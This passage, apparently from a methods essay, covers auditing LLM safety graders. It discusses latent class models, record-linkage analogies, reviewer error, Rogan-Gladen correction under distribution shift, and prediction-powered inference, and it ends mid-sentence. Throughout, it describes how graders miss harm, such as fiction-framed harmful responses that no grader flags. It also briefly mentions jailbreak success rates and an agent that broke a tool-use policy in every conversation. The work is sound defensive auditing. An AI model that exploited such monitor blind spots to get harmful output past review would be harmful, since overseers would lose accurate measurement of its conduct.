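Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the solution for three language-model judges. Let J be a judge's recall minus its false positive rate, and let v = π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of items that are truly positive. If the judges are conditionally independent, the covariance of the labels of judges j and k is vJⱼJₖ, and the third central moment of all three judges' labels, T, is v(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves (1 − 4v)/v. This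 gives v, then π, and then each judge's accuracy. The method fails with two judges because there are only three equations for five unknowns.

We can try this on the example log by adding a third grader with the same recalls as B and having B and the third grader each flag 0.4% of harmless responses at random. The ratio is 52.5, so v is 1/56.5, or 0.0177, and π is 0.0180. The model's estimates are about 1,800 harmful responses and a recall of 0.888 for the first grader. Even with the third grader, this is slightly worse than the capture-recapture estimate.

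The model sorts responses by the graders' verdicts, and all three graders give harmful fiction much the same verdicts as harmless text. The model therefore counts nearly all of the 600 as harmless. Because it has seven equations and seven unknowns, it also reproduces every observed frequency exactly, so a test of fit would not reveal the error.

### Models that allow dependence

A model can include dependence between graders instead of assuming independence, but each kind of dependence adds unknowns while the data stay the same. Dasylva and colleagues count the unknowns for a log-linear mixture of record pairs, and their count also applies to graders. With three graders, allowing any dependence between pairs of them on harmful items takes six unknowns. The prevalence is a seventh, and describing the harmless items takes at least one more, which makes at least eight unknowns for seven equations.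 Such a model is not identified, meaning that different values of the unknowns fit the data equally well.

More graders provide more equations, and five give 31, enough to fit a model with three hidden classes, perhaps ordinary harm, harmless responses, and a group that the graders occasionally flag. But whether this last group is harmful can't be determined from their labels, so somebody still has to decide. In the log with graders A and B, neither grader flagged 570 of the harmful fiction responses. If all 570 were harmless instead, every label and every human verdict on a flagged response would stay the same, but A's true recall would be 1,600/1,830, or 0.87.

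In 2004, the biostatisticians Albert and Dodd showed that for medical tests, a model with the wrong kind of dependence gives biased error rates, and that with only a few tests, the usual measures of fit may not distinguish it from the right model. *A case study in record linkage* (2005) notes that existing ways of estimating linkage errors can give different results. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) offers a method for files in which the true matches are well separated from other pairs, but calls the general problem "likely impossible" without labelled data.

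An auditor can report a range instead of a single figure. Ameur and colleagues calculate all the values that fit the judges' labels if dependence stays below some limit. In their simulated example, an AI agent succeeds on 52.5% of its tasks. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing for the actual amount of dependence in the simulation gives a range from 41.3% to 59.7%, which includes the true rate. An auditor can't get the limit from the judges' labels and needs another source, such as human labels. Without a limit, the table of recalls from 0.44 to 0.87 is about the best an auditor could publish.

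### Counting the links of each record

One way to avoid the independence assumption in record linkage is to model how many links each record receives rather than which fields agree, as in *On the consistent estimation of linkage errors without training data* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022).

Suppose a program links a survey to a census that lists everybody exactly once. Every survey record then has exactly one true partner. A record with no links is certainly a missed match, and a record with three links has at least two false ones. Let p be the chance that the program finds the true partner, and λ the average number of false links, which follow a Poisson distribution. The number of links per record then has

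mean = p + λ

variance = p(1 − p) + λ

Subtracting the variance from the mean gives p². If the mean is 1.10 links and the variance is 0.29, then p² is 0.81, recall is 0.90, λ is 0.20, and precision is 0.90/1.10, or 0.82. This calculation requires no human review of pairs, and it works however the fields depend on each other.

This simple version, close to one that Blakely and Salmond published in 2002, requires all records to be alike. In practice, people with common names attract more false links. If a tenth of the records average two false links and the rest have none, λ is still 0.20 on average, but the variance rises to 0.65 and the estimated recall falls to 0.67. With more extreme differences, the variance exceeds the mean and there is no solution. Dasylva and Goussanou therefore divide the records into hidden classes:

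number of links ~ Σ α_g × [Bernoulli(p_g) + Poisson(λ_g)]

where α_g is the share of records in class g. Recall is the average of the p_g, and precision is that average divided by the average number of links. The program must decide on each pair separately, which rules out the common practice of allowing at most one link per record.

The census must also be complete. Otherwise a record without links may belong to someone the census missed, and p becomes the product of coverage and recall. Dasylva and colleagues simulated lists that each covered 90% of a population. When agreements on different fields depended on each other, a model that assumed independence estimated the coverage at 83.0%. Estimates based on 1,000 clerical reviews averaged about 91% or 92%, depending on the method. The links-per-record model gave 90.0% with a program that found every true match. When the program missed 0.4%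 of them, the estimate fell to 89.6%, because the simple form of the model can't distinguish a missed match from a person missing from the list.

A single graded response has no equivalent of the one true partner. It is either harmful or harmless, and there is no count known in advance that would reveal a wrong label. Running the grader ten times on each response produces a count, but a response with zero flags could be harmless, or it could be harmful and missed by the grader every time. Nearly all the fiction responses would get zero flags, as would most of the log.

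An auditor can create something similar by planting harmful responses in the log and calculating the share that the grader flags, which is its recall on those responses. If the planted responses included no harmful fiction, the estimated recall for the example log would again be about 0.89.

### Checking a model with a small random sample

Capture-recapture needs one source that is equally likely to catch every type of harmful response. A random sample is such a source, because each harmful response has the same chance of being in it, whether or not a grader would detect it. An ordinary audit of a random sample can therefore be seen as capture-recapture with people in place of grader B.

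A sample too small to estimate recall may still show that a model is wrong. If the capture-recapture model were right and there were only 235 misses, a random sample of 500 unflagged responses would contain 1.2 misses on average, and four or more only about 3% of the time. The example log has 800 misses, so about 58% of such samples would contain four or more. With 1,000 reviews and a threshold of six misses, the chance of detecting the model's error rises to about 82%. An auditor who finds one miss in 500 has learned fairly little about whether the model is right.

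The auditor can also use the reviewed sample to correct the model's predictions. Ameur and colleagues tested a standard correction, augmented inverse-probability weighting, in simulations where humans reviewed a random 10% of the items. As the dependence between judges grew, the average error of the model without human labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the corrected estimate stayed within about 1 point. But 10% of the example log is 10,000 responses, and success rates near one half are much easier to estimate than rare misses.

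How much the model helps depends on which misses it can predict. Even a score that perfectly identified all 200 ordinary misses would reduce the standard deviation of an estimate from 500 random reviews only from 394 misses to about 342. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 600 fiction misses, which reviewers can find only by reading responses that no grader flagged as suspicious.

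## What happens when the reviewers make mistakes?

A random sample can expose a bad model only if people label the sample correctly, and every estimate so far has assumed that they do. Suppose instead that the reviewers of the example log recognise every harmful response but wrongly call 1% of the harmless unflagged ones harmful. There are 97,200 of those, so reading the whole log would produce 972 false misses beside the 800 real ones. The estimated recall would be 1,600/3,372, or 0.474, instead of 0.667. Much smaller error rates still matter:

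| Harmless unflagged responses called harmful | False misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.1% | 97 | 0.641 |
| 0.5% | 486 | 0.554 |
| 1% | 972 | 0.474 |
| 2% | 1,944 | 0.368 |

Reviewers' mistakes do more damage when harm is rarer. If one conversation turn in 1,800 is harmful, reviewers with a 1% error rate will wrongly label about 18 harmless turns as harmful for each truly harmful one.

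Reading more responses doesn't help. With 5,000 random unflagged responses and the same 1% error rate, the 95% interval for recall would be fairly narrow, from about 0.43 to 0.53, and would exclude the true value.

Overlooking harm distorts the recall estimate less, as long as reviewers overlook the same share everywhere. If they fail to recognise 10% of all harmful responses, they count 1,440 as caught and 720 as missed. Estimated recall is still 0.667, though estimated precision falls from 0.80 to 0.72. But if they recognise all the ordinary harm and only half of the harm in fiction, they count 1,600 as caught and 500 as missed, which raises estimated recall to 0.76.

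### How clerks go wrong in record matching

Some work on record matching, such as Dasylva's 2014 estimators, assumes that clerical reviews are error-free. That is a strong assumption when each reviewed pair represents thousands of others. In Statistics Canada's linkage of health surveys to death records, one clerk's mistake on a pair in the lowest band could have cut the estimated recall from 98% to 81% if nobody else had reviewed that pair.

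Abeysundera, Akpoué and colleagues (2016) describe the framework behind that audit in *Measuring the Quality of a Probabilistic Linkage through Clerical-Reviews*. Several clerks independently review each pair in a probability sample. A latent class model, like the one for three graders, estimates the clerks' error rates from the pattern of their agreements.

Repeated review works very well when reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers read every unflagged response in the example log and each has a 1% chance of calling a harmless one harmful, a majority vote reduces the false misses from 972 to about 29. The third reviewer needs to read only the responses on which the first two disagree, about 2% of the harmless ones.

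However, reviewers' errors can cluster just as a grader's do. Suppose half of each reviewer's false misses come from responses that mislead every reviewer, such as a harmless chemistry answer that sounds alarming. The majority vote still leaves about 490 false misses, and the estimated recall is 0.55. The latent class model can't detect these errors either, because three reviewers who make the same mistake look like three reviewers who are right.

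*Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) checks human reviewers against fingerprints in Texas court and prison records, a more reliable standard than other reviewers' judgments. Automated fingerprint matching has false-positive and false-negative rates of about 0.1% each. Three research assistants independently judged 5,000 pairs of records from names, dates of birth, race and some details of the case, and the majority decided whether each pair matched. The assistants were told to accept a match only if they were confident.

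The assistants accepted 161 pairs, of which about 4% were wrong, and found 92% of the true matches. So there were roughly 168 true matches, of which they missed 13. They also wrongly accepted about six of more than 4,800 non-matches, an error rate of 0.13%. Reviewers with these error rates would estimate the recall of the example log at 0.63, and the error in that estimate is tolerable.

Gross and Mueller-Smith nevertheless conclude that people are too reluctant to accept matches, especially for Hispanic people and women. With only 168 true matches, the error rates by group would have rested on a few dozen pairs each. The evidence comes instead from two matching programs that learned from the same 5,000 pairs, one using the assistants' labels and the other using the fingerprints:

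| Group | Recall, human labels | Recall, fingerprints | Precision, human labels | Precision, fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| White | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Men | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The case is strong for Hispanic people, because the program trained on fingerprints found many more of their matches and lost little precision. It is weaker for women, because recall rose 10 points but precision fell 12, and F1 was 0.84 for both programs. Some of these differences may also come from the cutoffs, which are hard to set well with so few training pairs.

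Gross and Mueller-Smith's explanation is convincing, though. The assistants paid too much attention to names and too little to dates of birth, and so made both kinds of error. A habit like this produces clusters of errors. A woman who changes her surname looks like two people to every reviewer who relies on names, so a second or third review will probably repeat the mistake, and a program that relies on names will make it too.

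### Disagreement about what is harmful

Unlike pairs of records, some chatbot responses may have no right label to find, because the written policy doesn't settle the case.

For the 240-response audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two of the researchers independently labelled each response as safe, harmful, or ambiguous (which included partial compliance). They gave the same label to 193 responses, or 80%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.70. They then discussed the other 47 until they agreed. The final labels were 74 safe, 58 harmful, and 108 ambiguous, so only 132 had a clear label.

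Only 47 labels were in dispute, so both researchers must have labeled at least 61 of the 108 ambiguous responses that way before any discussion. More careful reading would therefore not have removed most of the ambiguity. The harmful share of the sample ranges from 24% to 69%, depending on how the ambiguous responses are counted. These figures don't describe ordinary traffic, because the audit oversampled responses on which the graders disagreed.

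People can also apply the same label with different thresholds. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language-model grader labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One person labelled 161 pairs harmful, the other 103, and the grader 163. The grader agreed with the first person more than the two people agreed with each other. The grader's precision could be as high as 99% if the first person's labels are correct, but at most 63% if the second person's are.

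A written rule doesn't remove the disagreement. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, ten people labelled each sampled item after reading the specific rule it might violate. All had the relevant language as their first or main one. Their individual labels matched the benchmark's 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% of the time for responses. A language model produced the benchmark's labels, so some mismatches may be the model's errors rather than the people's. Still, responses seem harder to label than the requests that make up the rest of the benchmark, which would make audits of responses less reliable.

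Topic probably affects reviewers' error rates as well. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared GPT-4o's labels with those of bilingual annotators, kappa was 0.70 for health misinformation but 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.59 for conspiracy theories. The figure for conspiracy theories rose to 0.71 with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so many of those disagreements were between neighbouring labels. These figures measure agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators, so they can't show which was less consistent.

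The effect of language is harder to study because few projects can afford several reviewers per language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used one native speaker per language, so a strict annotator would look the same as a language with more harmful responses. Translating everything for a single team creates a different problem. When the researchers had GPT-4o label the same responses before and after translation into English, the two labels agreed 72% to 90% of the time, depending on the language. In Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o labeled more responses harmful after translation. It may have missed harm in the originals, or the translation may have introduced some. Harm introduced by translation could also mislead human reviewers.

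How an auditor assigns work to reviewers can also create clusters of errors. Suppose five reviewers read 100 unflagged responses each, and four of them wrongly call 0.5% of harmless responses harmful while the fifth does so for 3%. Each of these errors looks like a miss by the classifier. The average error rate is 1%, but the fifth reviewer produces three of the five expected false misses. If that person reads all the Swahili responses, the classifier will seem to miss more harmful responses in Swahili than in other languages. Assigning responses to reviewers at random avoids this, except where only one of them reads the language.

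### Correcting for known error rates

If an auditor knows how often reviewers err, the estimate can be corrected. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula for people who check whether a model's answers are correct, and it works the same way for harm. Let s be the share of harmful responses that reviewers call harmful, and α the share of harmless ones that they call harmful. If the true harmful share is θ, the share that reviewers report is

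r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

In the example, reviewers call 1,772 of the 98,000 unflagged responses harmful, so r is 0.01808. With s = 1 and α = 0.01, θ is 0.00808/0.99, or 0.00816, which gives the correct count of 800 misses.

Recall requires only one of the two error rates. If s and α are the same for flagged and unflagged responses, the factor s − α cancels, leaving

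recall = F(r_F − α) / [F(r_F − α) + U(r_U − α)]

where F and U are again the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and r_F and r_U are the shares that reviewers call harmful. But the result is extremely sensitive to α. If the true value is 1% and the auditor assumes 0.5%, the corrected recall is 0.55. If the auditor assumes 1.5%, it is 0.84.

The correction also makes the estimate noisier. Choi and colleagues give its variance as approximately

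Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(r̂) + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/m₀] / (s − α)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly harmful and truly harmless items used to measure the reviewers' error rates. With 500 random unflagged responses, a known α of 1% raises the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from 394 to about 590, and about one audit in nine would yield a corrected estimate of zero misses or fewer.

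In practice, the auditor has to estimate α. Measuring it on 1,000 harmless responses would add an error of about 310 misses, however large the audit was. Reducing that error to 100 misses would take about 9,500 responses that a more reliable method had confirmed to be harmless.

Choi and colleagues point out that one label per response can't determine recall without information about the reviewers. The same 1,772 reported misses imply a recall of 0.47 if the reviewers are perfect, 0.67 if α is 1%, and almost 1 if α is 1.8%. Choi and colleagues derive these corrections mathematically but don't test them on real reviewers. Their experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers.

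### When the same input confuses the grader and the reviewers

Choi and colleagues extend the correction to an automatic grader's error rates when the people checking it also make mistakes. They assume that the grader and the reviewers err independently, given whether a response is actually harmful. Reviewers would then recognise harmful responses equally often whether the grader caught or missed them, and clear harmless responses equally often whether or not the grader flagged them.

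The fiction templates break this assumption if reviewers also find fiction hard to judge. Take the reviewers who recognise all the ordinary harm but only half of the harm in fiction, and never call a harmless response harmful. Overall they recognise 2,100 of the 2,400 harmful responses, so s is 0.875. Suppose the auditor knows this figure exactly and applies the correction:

| | True number | Reviewers' count | After correction |
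|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,829 |
| Harmful responses missed | 800 | 500 | 571 |
| All harmful responses | 2,400 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Recall | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The correction gets the total number of harmful responses right but counts some of them in the wrong group. The reviewers overlooked harm only in responses the classifier missed, but the formula spreads the 300 overlooked responses over both those it caught and those it missed, so recall doesn't improve, and precision, which was correct before, is now too high.

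An auditor who knew about the fiction templates could apply the correction to them separately. With s = 0.5, the 300 recognised misses become 600, the correct number. The auditor would need a trustworthy set of harmful fiction on which to measure the reviewers, and someone would first have to suspect fiction.

Estimated precision can also be too high when reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier. In Lin and colleagues' audit, the topic of a refusal misled the grader. If it misled the reviewers in the same way, they would have confirmed some of the grader's false alarms.

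There is little direct evidence on how often people and safety graders fail together. The dataset in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) consists of borderline prompts that a strong grader had got wrong. Among the 225 prompts with at least two human labels, agreement between the labels was only 0.55 (kappa), even after the researchers reduced their four-point scale to two classes. Low agreement would be expected if the same prompts are hard for people and graders, but this result is only suggestive without a comparison set of prompts that the grader got right. The reason for shared errors is clearer in record matching, where clerks often have only the fields that the program used.

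### Second readings and disputed labels

The easiest protection is to read every apparent miss a second time. In the example log, an audit of 500 unflagged responses would produce about nine apparent misses, five of them false, so this would take very little time. If mistakes in the two readings are independent, the second will correct almost all of the false ones.

The auditor should review flagged and unflagged responses the same way. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of harmful responses. If two reviewers must confirm each miss but only one must confirm each caught response, the auditor counts 648 misses and 1,440 caught responses, and estimates recall at 0.69 instead of 0.67.

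To find harm that the first reviewer overlooked, a second person has to read a random subset of all the responses, not just the apparent misses, without knowing the first person's labels. When the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. It may be higher, because they can both make the same mistake. In the 240-response audit, the two researchers disagreed on 27 responses about whether the model had clearly complied with a harmful request. If each of those 27 had a right answer, their average error rate was at least 5.6%. Random unflagged responses should be much easier to label, but an error rate of 1% is plausible.

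A random subset is much less useful for measuring overlooked misses. If reviewers overlook 10% of the 800, there are 80 such responses among 98,000, and a second reading of 500 would contain 0.4 of them on average. The auditor could measure s on flagged responses, where harm is common, but would have to assume that reviewers do equally well on the harm the grader missed.

Reviewers also shouldn't see the grader's verdict. If they deferred to it in a fifth of the cases where it is wrong, they would accept 160 of the 800 misses as harmless and 80 of the 400 false alarms as harmful. Recall would then appear to be 0.72 and precision 0.84. Hiding the verdict doesn't help much if reviewers get flagged and unflagged responses in separate batches, so the auditor should mix them.

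None of this settles cases that the policy leaves open. If reviewers are forced to choose a label, their disagreements on these cases will look like errors by one of them. The correction formula is meaningless here because s and α are defined relative to a correct label, and these cases have none. A separate "disputed" label keeps them visible and gives whoever wrote the policy a list of cases to decide.

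The auditor can then report recall under two readings of the policy, a strict one in which all disputed responses count as harmful and a lenient one in which none do. Suppose a full review of the example log produced these labels:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 1,500 | 600 |
| Disputed | 200 | 900 |
| Clearly harmless | 300 | 96,500 |

Recall is 0.53 (1,700/3,200) under the strict reading and 0.71 (1,500/2,100) under the lenient one. Less than 1% of the unflagged responses are disputed, but the disputed ones outnumber the clear misses.

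Recall could fall outside these two values if someone later decides the disputed cases one by one. It would be 0.74 if all the flagged cases turned out to be harmful and all the unflagged ones harmless, and 0.50 if it were the other way round. The same calculation shows that the 240-response audit establishes little about individual graders. GPT-4o matched 103 of the 132 clear labels, but its agreement on the whole sample could be anywhere from 43% to 88%, depending on how the 108 ambiguous responses were settled.

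Sampling error widens this range further. A random sample of 500 unflagged responses would contain about three clear misses and five disputed ones, so the auditor should compute a confidence interval for each reading and report both.

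## Do error rates measured in one audit hold for another model or period?

An audit can also help correct a reported harm rate. In the example log, the grader flags 2.0% of responses, but 2.4% are harmful. An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can work back from the flag rate to the harm rate. Because audits are expensive, the auditor may want to reuse the same error rates for next month's log or for a new model.

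### Correcting a flag rate

The simplest correction multiplies the flag rate by precision. On the example log, this gives 2.0% × 0.80, or 1.6%. It removes the 400 false alarms but doesn't add the 800 misses, so the estimate is a third too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates in this way. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the most successful attack before the correction and the least successful after it. The correction could only lower the rates, because people labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. If StrongREJECT misses more harm under some attacks than under others, the corrected ranking could also be wrong.

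An attack usually counts as successful if the grader flags any of its responses to a request. Suppose the grader's precision is 22%, about what StrongREJECT achieved on the labelled responses, and it flags ten responses to one request. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%. If the ten flags are either all correct or all wrong, the chance is 22%. The paper's advice to collect several flagged responses per request therefore helps less when errors cluster by request.

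A correction that includes misses comes from the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen, who published it for medical screening tests in 1978. It is the formula that corrects for reviewers' mistakes, with the grader in the reviewers' place. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders:

true harm rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

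On the example log it gives (0.0200 − 0.0041)/(0.6667 − 0.0041), or 2.4%, which is correct.

The denominator is called Youden's J. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the standard error of the corrected rate grows roughly as 1/J, so a weak grader gives a very noisy result. As with reviewers, a small mistake in the false positive rate matters when harm is rare. Assuming 0.8% instead of 0.41% on the example log would give a harm rate of 1.8%. If the grader flags nothing, the formula can't give a rate above zero, even when there is harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the grader raised no flags and human review confirmed 23 defects.

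### When only the amount of harm changes

An auditor could also estimate the harm rate from the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are harmful (80% and 0.82%). This also gives 2.4% on the example log, but the two corrections give different estimates when the auditor applies them to another log.

Suppose harm doubles in every template next month, while the grader still catches the same share of it, so that the true harm rate is 4.8% and the flag rate is 3.6%. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates gives the correct 4.8%. An estimate using the old shares of flagged and unflagged items that were harmful, 80% and 0.82%, gives only 3.7%, because both shares rise when harm becomes more common.

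*Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases* (Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, 2017) compared corrections based on recall-type and precision-type rates, using 100 random splits of each of six public datasets. When class proportions differed between the test set and the target set, only the correction based on recall-type rates was unbiased. However, it was noisier, and on small datasets it could do worse than no correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same argument for language-model graders.

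*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested whether error rates carry over by varying the share of positive items in the calibration set, the human-labelled items used to estimate those rates. The share ranged from 30% to 70%, while about 51% of the test items were positive. The Rogan-Gladen estimate had an average bias below 0.7 percentage points, whereas the paper's own calibration method was off by up to 14 points. The test favoured Rogan-Gladen because changing the class balance alone should not change recall or the false positive rate.

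### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose fiction-framed prompts become more popular, so that in a second log of 100,000 responses, 10% are fiction-framed instead of 2%. Nothing has changed within each type. The grader still catches 89% of the harm in ordinary responses and none in fiction, and 30% of the fiction responses are still harmful.

| | Example log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction-framed responses | 2,000 | 10,000 |
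| Harmful responses | 2,400 | 4,653 |
| Flagged responses | 2,000 | 1,837 |
| Recall | 0.667 | 0.316 |
| **True harm rate** | **2.40%** | **4.65%** |
| Flag rate × old precision | 1.60% | 1.47% |
| Rogan-Gladen with old error rates | 2.40% | 2.15% |

The corrected rate has fallen even though the harm rate has nearly doubled, so the worse system looks safer. The grader flags fewer responses because there are fewer ordinary ones, and the formula therefore gives a lower estimate of harm. Any increase in the share of fiction would also lower the corrected rate, because each fiction response that replaces an ordinary one reduces the expected number of flags.

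Ameur and colleagues give the exact bias of a correction that uses old error rates:

bias = [θ × (change in recall) + (1 − θ) × (change in false positive rate)] / J

where θ is the new harm rate and J comes from the old audit. Here recall has dropped by 0.351 and the false positive rate has hardly changed, so the bias is about −2.5 points. The order of two systems reverses when the difference between their biases is larger than the true difference and favours the worse system. The true difference here is 2.25 points, which is just small enough.

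Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If a grader has a 10% chance of catching one type of harm and a 90% chance of catching another, a majority vote over three independent runs changes these to 2.8% and 97.2%, so overall recall depends even more on the mix of harm types.

### Correcting each type separately

An auditor who can tell fiction from ordinary responses can apply the correction to each type separately. For the 90,000 ordinary responses in the second log, the old error rates give the correct count of 1,653 harmful ones. For fiction, recall and the false positive rate are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate.

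Ameur and colleagues show that this kind of correction is possible under three conditions. The grader's error rates within each type must be the same in the old and new data. The old audit must include both harmful and harmless items of every type that occurs in the new data. Within each type, the grader must also be informative, meaning that its recall differs from its false positive rate. The grader does not meet this last condition on the fiction responses.

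Without further information, we can say only that the harm rate of the second log is between 1.65% and 11.65%, because anywhere from none to all of the 10,000 fiction responses could be harmful. In Ameur and colleagues' example, an AI agent succeeds on 52.5% of its tasks, and a fifth of its tasks are of types missing from the calibration data. The range for its success rate is 44.5% to 64.5%. Applying error rates from short tasks to all tasks gives 43.1%, which is outside that range.

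The auditor can narrow the range by reading some of the fiction. If 30 of 100 random fiction responses from the second log are harmful, the estimated harm rate for the whole log is 4.65%, with a 95% interval from about 3.8% to 5.6%, treating the ordinary part as known. The auditor could instead assume that 30% of fiction is still harmful, as in the old audit. That is true here, but it is an assumption about users and the chatbot as well as the grader.

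The repair gets harder when there are many types. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, defined by the length of an agent's work, the kind of task and how often the agent used tools. With 600 calibration labels, types with at least five successes and five failures covered 21% of the new data, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the error was still 7.7 points. A random human audit of 12% of the new data had an error of about 2 points throughout. These results are for success rates, which are much easier to estimate than rates of rare harm.

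### New versions of coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measures how well error rates carry over in practice, though its main data come from coding agents, not safety. Li took 35 public submissions that use mini-SWE-agent, a program that lets different language models repair software. Language-model graders decided whether each repair solved its problem. The study used 250 problems, with the software projects' own tests as the reference answers.

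For 20 pairs of an older and a newer version, Li estimated the error rates of each of three graders on the older version and used them to correct that grader's score for the newer one. The correction made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and more than a third of the corrected rates were below 0% or above 100% before Li limited them to that range.

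The reason is again the division by J. Let D be the true difference between two versions, and let δ be the part of the newer version's score that comes from the grader treating its work differently. Then

error of the raw comparison = δ − (1 − J) × D

error after using the old error rates = δ / J

With J = 0.3, a true improvement of 2 points and a δ of 5 points, the raw comparison is off by 3.6 points and the corrected one by 16.7. The three graders had median J values between 0.19 and 0.38 on these pairs.

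The correction would have added some error even if the graders had treated all versions alike, because it also magnifies sampling noise. To measure this effect, Li simulated graders whose error rates were the same for every version. The correction multiplied their average error by about 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the simulation, compared with 5.2 for the real graders. No simulated value reached 5.2, so the real graders' error rates must have differed between versions. In particular, the graders accepted more wrong repairs from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same problems.

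The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to safety graders. The graders in the study typically accepted between 40% and 66% of wrong repairs, while the example log's grader has a J of 0.66 and would magnify errors much less. The error also rose less with the study's fourth grader, from 3.5 to 5.2 points, though that grader became unavailable before it had finished. The tests that supplied the reference answers also make mistakes. Still, the correction made comparisons worse on average in two other datasets, one of web agents and one of customer-service agents.

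A single habit of the model being graded can change a grader's error rate. In the customer-service data, the written policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o did so much less often, but the reference answers didn't take the rule into account. One grader rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those rejections. On the retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude, although GPT-4o was 9 points worse by the reference answers. Error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations couldn't have corrected this reversal.

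Some teams check a grader by re-running it on a fixed set of labelled outputs. Li points out that this check detects changes in the grader but not errors caused by new outputs. The grader in the example would pass, because its labels on the old responses stay the same no matter how much fiction the second log contains.

### Testing whether harm is below a limit

A company may need to decide only whether the harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test that uses an imperfect grader and a smaller set of human labels. It converts the limit L into the flag rate that the grader would produce at that limit:

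c = a + (s − a) × L

where s is recall and a is the false positive rate. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

cutoff = c − 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/n + L²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²a(1 − a)/n₀]

Here n is the number of graded items, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items with human labels. The system passes if its flag rate is below the cutoff. The multiplier 1.645 is meant to keep the chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit to 5%.

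Suppose the limit is 3%, and the auditor measured the example log's error rates on 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless responses. Then c is 2.40% and the cutoff is 2.11%. The example log has a flag rate of 2.00% and passes, as it should. The second log has a flag rate of 1.84% and also passes, even though its true harm rate is 4.65%, because the margin allows for sampling error in the old error rates but not for a change in those rates.

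Feng and colleagues also assume that the human-labelled items are independent. If clustering gave those labels a design effect of 4, the cutoff would fall to 1.83% and the example log would no longer pass. They acknowledge that the test may be inaccurate when failures are rare, because it relies on a normal approximation.

Adding the grader's labels may not help. Feng and colleagues derive how good a grader must be for their test, which combines its labels with human ones, to detect a safe system more often than a test on the human labels alone. With a random human sample, a limit of 3% and a harm rate of 2.4%, J² would have to exceed 0.52. The example log's grader has a J² of 0.44, so an auditor would do better to use only the human labels. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, another way of combining human and grader labels usually did better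 than their own.

### Prediction-powered inference

That other way is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The grader labels the whole log, people label a random sample of the same log, and the sample is used to remove the grader's bias:

estimated harm rate = flag rate in the log + average of (human label − grader label) in the sample

Both labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, so each miss in the sample adds 1 to the sum of differences and each false alarm subtracts 1. A random sample of 1,000 responses from the second log contains, on average, about 31.8 misses and 3.7 false alarms, so the correction is 2.8 points. This raises the estimate from the flag rate of 1.84% to the true rate of 4.65%.

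This is Dasylva's model-assisted estimator with the grader's labels as the predictions, so it is unbiased whatever mistakes the grader makes, provided the sample is random and the human labels are correct. If the grader flagged nothing, the flag rate would be zero and the estimate would be the harm rate that people found in the sample. If it flagged everything, the correction would cancel the false alarms.

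The sample must come from the log in question. Adding the example log's correction of 0.4 points to the second log's flag rate gives 2.24%, which is about as wrong as the Rogan-Gladen result. Items can have unequal chances of selection, as in adaptive audits, if the auditor weights the differences accordingly.

The grader's accuracy affects only the precision of the estimate. With 1,000 human labels, the standard errors are:

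| | Example log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.48 points | 0.67 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 points | 0.59 points |

On the example log, using the grader helps almost as much as doubling the number of human labels. On the second log, where the grader misses more, it helps about as much as adding 28% more labels.

A poor grader can even make the estimate worse than human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this in large samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

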